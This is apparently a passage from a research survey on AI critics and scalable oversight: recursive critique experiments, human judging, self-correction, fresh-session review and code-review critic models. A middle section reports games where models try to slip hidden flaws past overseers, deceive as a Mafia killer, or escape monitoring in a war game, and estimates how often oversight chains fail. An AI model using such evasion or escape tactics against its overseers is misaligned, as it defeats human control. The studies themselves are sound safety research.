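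| Task | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual patterns | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
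| Average | 64.3% | 75.7% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 78.8% |

People at higher levels also worked faster and were more confident. The average time fell from 16.8 minutes for an answer to 15.4 for a critique and 13.8 for a critique of critiques, while confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.6 to 3.9 and then 4.0. In mathematics, however, judges of critiques took about a minute longer than people who answered the question themselves.

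Those times leave out the earlier work. Counting everyone's time, a critique of critiques took about 78 minutes, a vote of three critiques 80 and a vote of five answers 84, so the comparison with voting is fair. The judge beat the vote of five answers by 4.5 points on average but the vote of three critiques by only 1.6, which is one question in 64. Most of the improvement therefore came from having critiques at all. The critique of critiques never did worse than the vote of three critiques, but the difference on any single task could easily be chance.

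However, the judges did more than count the earlier answers. Following the majority of the two answers and two critiques, and breaking ties at random, would have scored 74.1%, about six points lower than the judges.

Wen and colleagues added another level of critique for English reading and mathematics. Accuracy rose to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.0% and 91.2% for a vote of three critiques of critiques. The gains over voting were about three questions in English and two in mathematics. Each person at this level took about 14 minutes, and confidence rose slightly again, to 3.8 in English and 4.0 in mathematics.

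### People judging a model that outperforms them

The same participants then judged two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, one with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 72 billion. The questions were the hardest multiple-choice items from the school mathematics exam and reading questions from a test for English majors. The model answered each question and wrote up to two levels of critique of its own work, and a person gave the final answer.

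| Task and model | Person alone | Model's answer | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

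People working alone did worse than the model, but people judging the model's answers did better than it in all four cases. Further levels of critique added little accuracy. Averaged over the four cases, accuracy was 62.1% for people judging answers, 64.5% for people judging critiques and 64.1% for people judging critiques of critiques. The average time per question fell from 22.8 minutes for people working alone to 20.6 for those judging answers, 19.7 for those judging critiques and 18.2 for those judging critiques of critiques. Average confidence rose from 2.7 for people working alone to 3.4 for those judging answers, and was near 3.6 at the next two levels.

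Some of the improvement came from the model. By its second round of self-critique, it averaged 61.9% without human help, so the human judge at the top added about two points. Wen and colleagues compare people with the model here, but not with a vote of equal effort.

They also removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. A chain of critiques is least likely to work when the model makes the same mistake every time, because every answer and critique the judge reads may contain it. Without those questions, the results probably overstate how well people would oversee the model on unfiltered work.

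### Reading the model's own case

Rising confidence helps only if people become surer of right answers than of wrong ones. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that a model was usually, but not always, correct. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, here that the model is probably right.

In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they guessed, discussed it with a GPT-3.5 model and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the answer the model had given beforehand was right for exactly three of each person's four.

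People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. The model's answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people ended with the right answer in 72 of them. Their overall accuracy implies that they ended with the wrong answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right. As critics, they accepted about 63% of wrong answers and rejected about 18% of correct ones. These rates are close to the 71% and 19% for the models that judged medical images.

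In 20 of the 72 successful cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the probabilities they gave were less accurate on average, because the model was right three times in four and trusting it usually helped.

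The second study gave people more time and outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list began with the exact meanings of the two words that distinguished the options.

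People with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 got 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Experts judged that for each wrong answer, at least one item on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. But the lists did not make people more accurate, as in the failed agent runs where evidence against an error went unused.

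An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

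Wen and colleagues' participants beat the model, but Recchia and colleagues' participants didn't. One possible explanation is that Wen and colleagues' participants read two answers that could disagree, while most of Recchia and colleagues' participants read or heard only one recommendation. The benefit of seeing arguments for both sides when the model was wrong is consistent with that explanation, but the filtered questions may also account for much of the difference.

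### Weak critics and strong critics

In Wen and colleagues' last experiment, a model replaced the person as final judge. They used Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, all with the same additional training, on mathematics problems with known answers. One model answered a problem and critiqued its own work for some number of levels, and another model gave the final verdict. The researchers used these verdicts to train a reward model, which scores answers, and tested how well it picked the best of several attempts at 512 new problems. Their measure was

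performance recovered = share of problems where the chosen answer is right / share where at least one attempt is right.

If at least one attempt is correct on 80% of problems and the reward model picks a correct one on 60%, the reward model recovers 75% of the possible performance.

A 7-billion-parameter judge generally benefited from a model's self-critiques when that model was larger than the judge. When the judge was larger, it did better by judging the answers directly. Wen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's self-critiques give a weaker judge useful signals, while a weaker model's can mislead a stronger judge. An added layer of critique therefore helps when it supplies something the judge could not have worked out alone.

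These judges also had a narrower task than the people in the other experiments. They only chose the better of two answers or critiques, so when both answers were wrong they could not give a correct one.

In a separate test on five sets of questions covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, individual models answered and then critiqued themselves for up to three levels. In most cases the models struggled at every level of critique to match the accuracy of their first answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved a little from level to level, while Google's Gemma 2 was less successful. Wen and colleagues attributed the general weakness to the scarcity of critiques in training data, which DeepSeek later addressed when training its critic.

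*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weaker model suggest a direction for revision that does not mislead a stronger model, which then uses its own knowledge to improve the answer. This is easier for the weaker model than choosing the right answer. When the critiques were good, they improved stronger models without retraining. The researchers then filtered out poor critiques and trained the stronger models to behave as they did with the good ones, which improved them further. This is a new method, not a replication of recursive self-critiquing, because no one judges the critiques of critiques.

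### A chain of overseers

In a chain of overseers, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and if the check succeeds, the stronger model oversees the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

They treat each check as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each model has two ratings per game, one for each role, calculated from its wins and losses in the same way as Elo ratings in chess. If the overseer's rating is *E*ₒ and the opponent's is *E*ₚ, then

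P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₚ − *E*ₒ)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about one chance in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

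The researchers then had models play four games meant to resemble oversight.

| Game | What the overseer does | What the opponent does | Ratings as general ability rises | Estimated success of the chain at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Argues for an assigned answer | Overseers improve, opponents stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer | Plays the killer and tries to avoid suspicion | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
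| Hidden flaws in code | Inspects a program for hidden behaviour | Inserts a flaw that ordinary tests miss | Opponents improve much faster | 10.0% |
| War game | Monitors an AI at a fictional company | Plays the AI and tries to escape | Overseers improve, opponents stay roughly level | 9.4% |

The last column is the estimated chance that a chain with the best number of steps succeeds when the final model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other figures but barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games.

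In the code game, stronger opponents were more likely to write flaws that worked, and a flaw that fails the tests counts as a win for the overseer. Among working flaws, overseers were no worse at catching those written by stronger models.

### When more steps help

A chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step, so Engels and colleagues multiply together the probabilities of winning each step. Splitting the distance into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail.

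Suppose the overseer's and opponent's ratings in a game both rise point for point with general ability, and the overseer's is 400 points higher when the two models are equally able. The first overseer has to reach a model 800 points above it in general ability.

| Steps | Opponent's rating minus overseer's, at each step | Chance of winning a step | Chance the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
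| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here. For a model 1,600 points ahead, the best chain has eight steps of the same size, and the chance of success falls to 11%, the square of 33%. A stronger target therefore lowers the chance of success even with no limit on the number of steps, because the chain needs either more steps or harder ones.

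When the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, extra steps lower the success rate. With a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 6% and four steps less than 2%. In games that strongly favour the overseer, Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps approaches one per 174 points of general ability.

The games follow the same logic. In debate, Mafia and the war game, overseers improve faster than opponents as general ability rises, so the best number of oversight steps grows with the ability gap. In the code game, overseers start ahead but opponents overtake them, so two steps are best for middle-sized gaps and one step is best for larger ones.

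Engels and colleagues would like such estimates to play the role that failure rates play in other industries. US standards, for example, call for the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. If a chain fails with probability *p*, and developers run a new one every τ years, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half is

half-life = τ × log(½) / log(1 − *p*).

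A chain that ran once a year and failed 10% of the time would have a half-life of 6.6 years. If it failed 48.3% of the time, the rate estimated for debate, its half-life would be about one year.

### Measured games and calculated chains

The experiments measured only win rates in single games, and no model that lost to its overseer went on to oversee a stronger one. The chain estimates assume that ratings keep following the fitted straight lines without levelling off, and that a model can be trusted as the next overseer once its own overseer has beaten it. Beating a model at Mafia doesn't make it trustworthy, so a real chain would also need a way to correct each model it checks.

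The opponents were also instructed to deceive, and may behave differently from a model trained to deceive. In the war game, a language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the games as the person the AI tried to manipulate, so the results partly reflect the narrating model's tendencies.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Shared failures make stacked critics less useful, but they leave more chains intact, because a single failure is enough to break a chain. Two steps that each succeed half the time both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, and 50% of the time if they always fail together. But a weak check can also make the next one worse, for example by leaving a slight bias in a model that then becomes an overseer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge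 that such links could make errors either grow or shrink along the chain, and single games can't show which.

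## Reviewing in a fresh session or with a different model

Most people who have AI check AI's work ask the model that wrote it to look it over, open a new conversation with the same model, or paste the work into a different one, rather than building a chain of overseers. A reviewer in a new conversation doesn't have the dialogue that led to the work, and a different model also hasn't had the same training as the writer.

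### Errors in a model's own reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model handles an error differently when it appears in its own reply. Suppose a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. In one version of the test, the user's message also states that the answer is 3, and the model responds. In the other, Tsui writes the same false answer into the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge it needs but does not use it on its own output. Tsui defines

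blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. Fourteen open models had an average blind spot of 64.5% on tasks ranging from simple sums to long mathematical solutions. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%.

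Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several widely used collections of example answers, the typical answer has no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer polished answers. Collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, typically contain 30 to 170 such words per example. Training a small model on 5,306 examples of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

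The 64.5% figure does not apply to reasoning models, which showed little or no blind spot. Newer models that answered without reasoning first still had the blind spot, including Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made on their own as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *RiddleBench* (2025) found a similar problem in a reasoning model, QwQ 32B, which flagged 17.3% of its own flawed arguments and 44.1% of another model's. Its own flawed arguments came from puzzles it had failed to solve, so the gap may partly reflect how hard those puzzles were for it.

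### Answers that were already right

Every reply in Tsui's main test contained an error, so the test could not show whether a prompt to reconsider turns right answers into wrong ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a reasoning model that correctly answered 220 to a counting problem. Allowed to reason for longer, it wrote "Wait", concluded that it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. Of 80 sampled cases in which longer reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, 54 followed this pattern.

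Early research on self-correction found the same harm. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the loop once the answer was right.

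Huang and colleagues also re-examined the sentence-writing task on which *Self-Refine* had reported a large gain. *Self-Refine*'s feedback prompt contained fuller instructions than its original request. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the request, a single attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Whether review helps depends on how much there is to fix. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review corrects and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

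change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*,

and review helps only if *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *s*). *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that one method, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote questions to check its own answers, corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. At those rates the break-even point is about 84%. A model that was right 90% of the time would lose 2.7 points by checking itself, even though the review corrected wrong answers five times as often as it spoiled right ones.

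The same arithmetic helps explain a result in *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions. Across five models, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and it did the most damage on easy questions, where more of the first answers were right.

Hou and colleagues, who call such damage over-correction, added the instruction "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to eight existing methods running on GPT-3.5. All eight became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The best fell from 89.4% to 27.7%, and Self-Refine fell from 75.9% to 18.2%. Their own system, which has separate judging and correcting agents, scored 94.1%, and removing either agent lowered that to between 75% and 77%. Because the added instruction was about tricks in the question, the drop is more direct evidence of harm from indiscriminate suspicion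 than of harm from a critic reviewing right answers.

Newer models do better where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Anyone can check a solution by substituting the values. Self-correction removed an average of 66% of the errors, and it changed no more than 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong.

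On multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right ones to wrong, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Gemini 3 Pro started at 84.0% and gained about one point. *Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* therefore no longer holds as a general rule, but gains are small or absent where the model has no easy way to test its answers.

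### Rating work in the conversation that produced it

A reviewer in a fresh session does not see the conversation that produced the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects models' ratings of code changes and other actions. They showed ten models, up to GPT-5, the same item either in the user's message in a new conversation or in the conversation where the model had produced it.

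For code, tests established which changes worked. When GPT-5 rated the changes in a new conversation, a working change had a 0.99 probability of getting a higher rating than a failing one, where 0.5 is chance. That probability fell to 0.92 in the original conversation, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply. The inflated ratings went mostly to failing code, just as vision models judging their own answers to medical questions mostly inflated the ratings of wrong answers.

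More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model in a new conversation that it or another model had written the code usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias depended on the work appearing as the model's own earlier turn, and in the coding tests it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same layouts, the score stayed at 0.99. Developers who test a self-reviewing model on a fixed set of code it didn't write would therefore miss the problem.

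### Ten ways to review thirty pieces of work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on listing what is wrong with a piece of work, which is harder than rating a finished change. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing part. Each of ten kinds of review covered every piece three times, for 900 sessions in all.

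Song distinguishes four ways in which a reviewer can be independent of the writer:

- Context: the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
- Repetition: the reviewer reads the work once, with no memory of an earlier round.
- Role: the reviewer does not work as the writer's subordinate.
- Model: the reviewer is a different model.

Song also varied whether the reviewer received the original request or only the work. A program compared each reviewer's findings with the list of planted errors. Precision is the share of findings that match a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two into a score that is high only when both are high.

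| Reviewer | What it received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | The original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second pass | The conversation and its first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, new session as a sub-agent | Request and work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
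| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

Review in a fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than review in the same session, which could easily be chance. The fresh session's F1 score was 37.2% in the first run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third, so scores varied far more between runs than between the two kinds of review. Only the second pass in the same session was significantly worse than the fresh session.

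Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, originally reported a larger advantage for fresh sessions, based on the first run alone. A corrected version leaves out one same-session run because 92% of its findings appear word for word in the script that created the result files, and Song could not confirm that a model had written them. The fresh session's lead is statistically significant only if that run is included.

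Khullar and colleagues found a much clearer benefit from a new conversation than Song did. In their coding tests, the bias was strongest for work the model had just produced. The difference is probably partly because Song's errors were planted elsewhere, not made by Claude in the conversation under review. Listing errors is also harder than rating, and Tsui's test with natural mistakes suggests that a fresh session cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

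### One model twice, or two models once

Different reviewers may find different errors even when they find similar numbers of them. In the first run, the fresh-session review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4, which also saw only the work, found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0 points.

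If the two models' detections had been independent, the expected share found by at least one would have been

56/150 + 64/150 − (56/150 × 64/150) = 64.1%,

or about 96 errors instead of 85. Both reviewers missed 65 errors, compared with the 54 expected under independence. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude had found (63%) but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed (31%). The two models' blind spots therefore overlapped in part, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when some errors are harder to spot than others.

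The comparison can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a stronger reviewer, because GPT-5.4 was both. On the 29 pieces for which both GPT-5.4 sessions succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. The second Claude review in the comparison also happened to be a poor one. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the second review found only eight errors that the first had missed. Across all the runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%.

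Other comparisons give some support to the idea that models look for different things. Two fresh sessions of Claude shared 52% of the errors that either found, while Claude and the outside models shared 37% to 46%. All six outside reviews scored higher than all four Claude reviews on the tutorials, but Claude did best on its own code. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. A keyword search classed 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms as gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these denied that a real feature or tool existed.

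### How much weight the experiment can bear

Song worked alone. Claude, whose reviews are the baseline, also wrote the artifacts, planted the errors, and helped write the analysis scripts and the paper. The Claude reviews were done before the others and are preserved only as transcribed summaries. Song describes the remaining records as unverified rather than clean. GPT-5.4 ran inside a coding tool that can read files, and no record shows which folder it could access. Its findings never mention the answer file, but that does not rule out access.

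The matching program is a greater worry, because nobody checked its decisions by hand. A finding needs 2 points to count as correct and naming the right line earns 3, so a reviewer can get credit for objecting to the right line for the wrong reason. The program also compares words in each finding with descriptions in Korean, while 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. This may have understated what Claude found and widened the mixed pair's lead. In a follow-up experiment on the same artifacts, a revised matching program scored a single fresh-session review at 37.6%, and Song reports that rescoring the original reviews gives about the same figure. Changing the program alone can therefore shift the score by more than the differences between most reviewers.

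If a reviewer finds a real flaw that nobody planted, that finding counts as a false alarm, so the measured precision is probably too low for every reviewer. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes naturally. Song also reports only recall for the pairs of reviews, although someone would have to read the false alarms from both reviews.

As an outside check, Song reanalysed published verdicts from two models that had reviewed their own answers and from Claude 3 Opus, which had reviewed the same answers. Pairing a model's own review with Claude's caught 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the model itself, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The data came from older models and simple right-or-wrong verdicts, so they leave the question open. The evidence is enough to justify trying a second strong model when missed errors would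 be serious, but not to predict how many more errors it will find.

### More rounds by one reviewer

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 30 artifacts in a fresh session, then review them again in a new one. Depending on the condition, the second reviewer received only the work, the work with the first reviewer's questions, or the work with those questions plus answers from another session.

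All three versions scored lower than stopping after one review. F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303 with questions and answers, 0.293 with questions alone and 0.263 with a second independent reading. With questions and answers, the average number of planted errors found per artifact rose from 2.64 to 3.03, but false alarms rose from 5.23 to 8.47. Song argues that the first round finds the easy errors, and that a reviewer asked for more produces doubtful objections when it cannot find real ones. Some reviewers also began to criticise the answers instead of the work, which accounted for three of four new findings in one pilot case. Telling reviewers to leave the answers alone reduced false alarms only slightly.

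The scoring exaggerates the loss in F1 because it counts repeated findings against the reviewer, and two independent readings naturally repeat each other. Without the repeats, the averages imply an F1 of about 0.41 for one review and 0.35 for two independent ones, which roughly halves the gap. The second reading also raised recall from 52.9% to 62.0%, so it may still be worthwhile if a meta-critic can discard false objections with little extra work, but Song did not test a meta-critic.

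### What to keep from the reviewer

Withholding the original request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as zero. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), another of Song's reports, attributes effective checking to separate sessions and restricted information, not to extra rounds or more elaborate structure. In a three-stage pilot by Song, later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and confirmed them.

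A reviewer who hasn't seen the user's request cannot notice that the work answers a different question, as 50 of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems did. Tests with planted errors cannot detect this drawback of hiding the request.

A better reason to hide the writer's reasoning from the critic is that flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models on school mathematics. In 55% to 78% of cases, the models gave the right final answer without correcting the error in their written reasoning. A critic reading that reasoning could find the mistake and wrongly reject a correct answer.

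### A critic whose verdict does not decide

*GANDR* applies this kind of separation to legal questions. One agent drafts an answer from eight retrieved passages. A critic running on the same model in a separate conversation receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the drafter's reasoning. It checks whether the source cited for each claim supports it.

The system accepts an answer if its five required parts appear in order, regardless of the critic's verdict. The first draft passed this check in 98.6% of runs. In the other 13 runs, the system reported failure after its permitted rewrites, so the critic's advice never turned a failing draft into a passing one.

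The system reached the right conclusion with only traceable citations on 70.8% of 185 questions. A single model given the same answer structure and told to check itself did so on 59.5%. The critic's feedback cannot explain this difference, because almost every answer was final before the feedback could affect it. The drafter's prompt also left out the self-checking instructions, which may account for part of the gain.

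When the researchers made acceptance depend on the critic, requiring it to approve 95% of an answer's claims, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Judged against the labels of two law-trained annotators, the critic caught 88% of the poorly supported claims, and 80% of its objections were right. But when nearly every claim must pass, even occasional false objections cause frequent rejections. If the critic wrongly objects to one sound claim in ten, 47% of answers with six sound claims fail. The system then rewrote almost every answer, and the rewrites got worse with each round.

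The check of form has the opposite weakness, because it can pass a citation to a real passage that does not support the claim. In one contract question, the draft cited a clause on revenue sharing for a claim about who owned intellectual property. The program passed the answer, but the critic marked the claim as unsupported, so the user received the answer with the objection attached.

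## Critic models in software code review

Like the critic in *GANDR*, most AI systems that review software comment on the work and leave the decision to someone else. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove, and a colleague reads it before it joins the main code. Errors in code are often easier to confirm than errors in a legal answer, because a reviewer can run the program and watch it fail, although someone must first think of an input that makes it fail.

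### CriticGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, so a rater who misses a bug rewards the model for buggy code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to help raters find bugs. It reads a question and ChatGPT's code, quotes the lines it flags as faulty and explains the problems. Newer models overtook CriticGPT long ago, but the same trade-offs apply to later critic models.

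Most of CriticGPT's training data came from subtle bugs that contractors inserted into ChatGPT's code and then described as if they had caught them in review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

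When a bug has been planted in the code, raters know what a good critique should contain. They agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

OpenAI compared the critics with contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the model's critique to the contractor's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and then because they lacked knowledge of particular libraries. The researchers expected that some people could outperform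 the models.

The critics also invented bugs, and the versions that found more real bugs tended to invent more too. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *k* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *k* favours longer critiques, which catch more real problems but also report more that don't exist. The researchers could not say which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because they would have had to repeat the whole training process for each one.

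People working with CriticGPT did better on this trade-off than the critic alone. Contractors received its comments already filled in and could keep, delete, edit or add to them. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented bugs and quibbles. They were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, but had more of both problems. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they worked mainly as a meta-critic, which fits the drop in invented bugs and quibbles.

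OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reread the answer alongside the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second rater reviewed answers rated flawless without a critique, they did so in 6% of cases. Part of the difference comes from CriticGPT selecting which answers people reread, and part may come from raters believing persuasive objections.

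### Finding bugs, then filtering them

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that it wasn't suitable for practical use. They built their reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read a project's whole codebase and run code. When they gave GPT-5 only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Letting it read the codebase and run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further. A change that looks wrong by itself may turn out to be right when the reviewer reads the code that depends on it.

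Anthropic launched a reviewer with a separate filtering stage in March 2026. Its documentation, *Code Review*, describes several agents that read the pull request and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of bug. A verification step then checks every suspected bug against how the code actually behaves and discards the false alarms. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them next to the relevant lines, but it never approves or blocks a change.

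The verification step is a meta-critic, and it makes suspicious agents practical in the way the first section described. It also has better evidence than a model that only rereads an objection, because it can compare the objection with the code's behaviour. Teams can set their own standard of evidence, for example by requiring any claim about behaviour to cite a specific line rather than rely on a function's name. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so a company with 100 pull requests a day would pay $1,500 to $2,500 daily, and more if it wanted a new review after every revision.

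### What the developers report

OpenAI's engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to its comments were positive.

Anthropic's figures look better. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines. It also caught a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would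 have missed it.

The two companies measured different things. An engineer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is trivial, or act on a wrong one because that is quicker than arguing, so 52.7% is only a rough guide to how many comments were right. Wrong comments that engineers ignore without marking presumably don't count towards Anthropic's 1%. The true rate of false alarms for both products probably lies between the two companies' figures. Both companies also sell the products they are reporting on.

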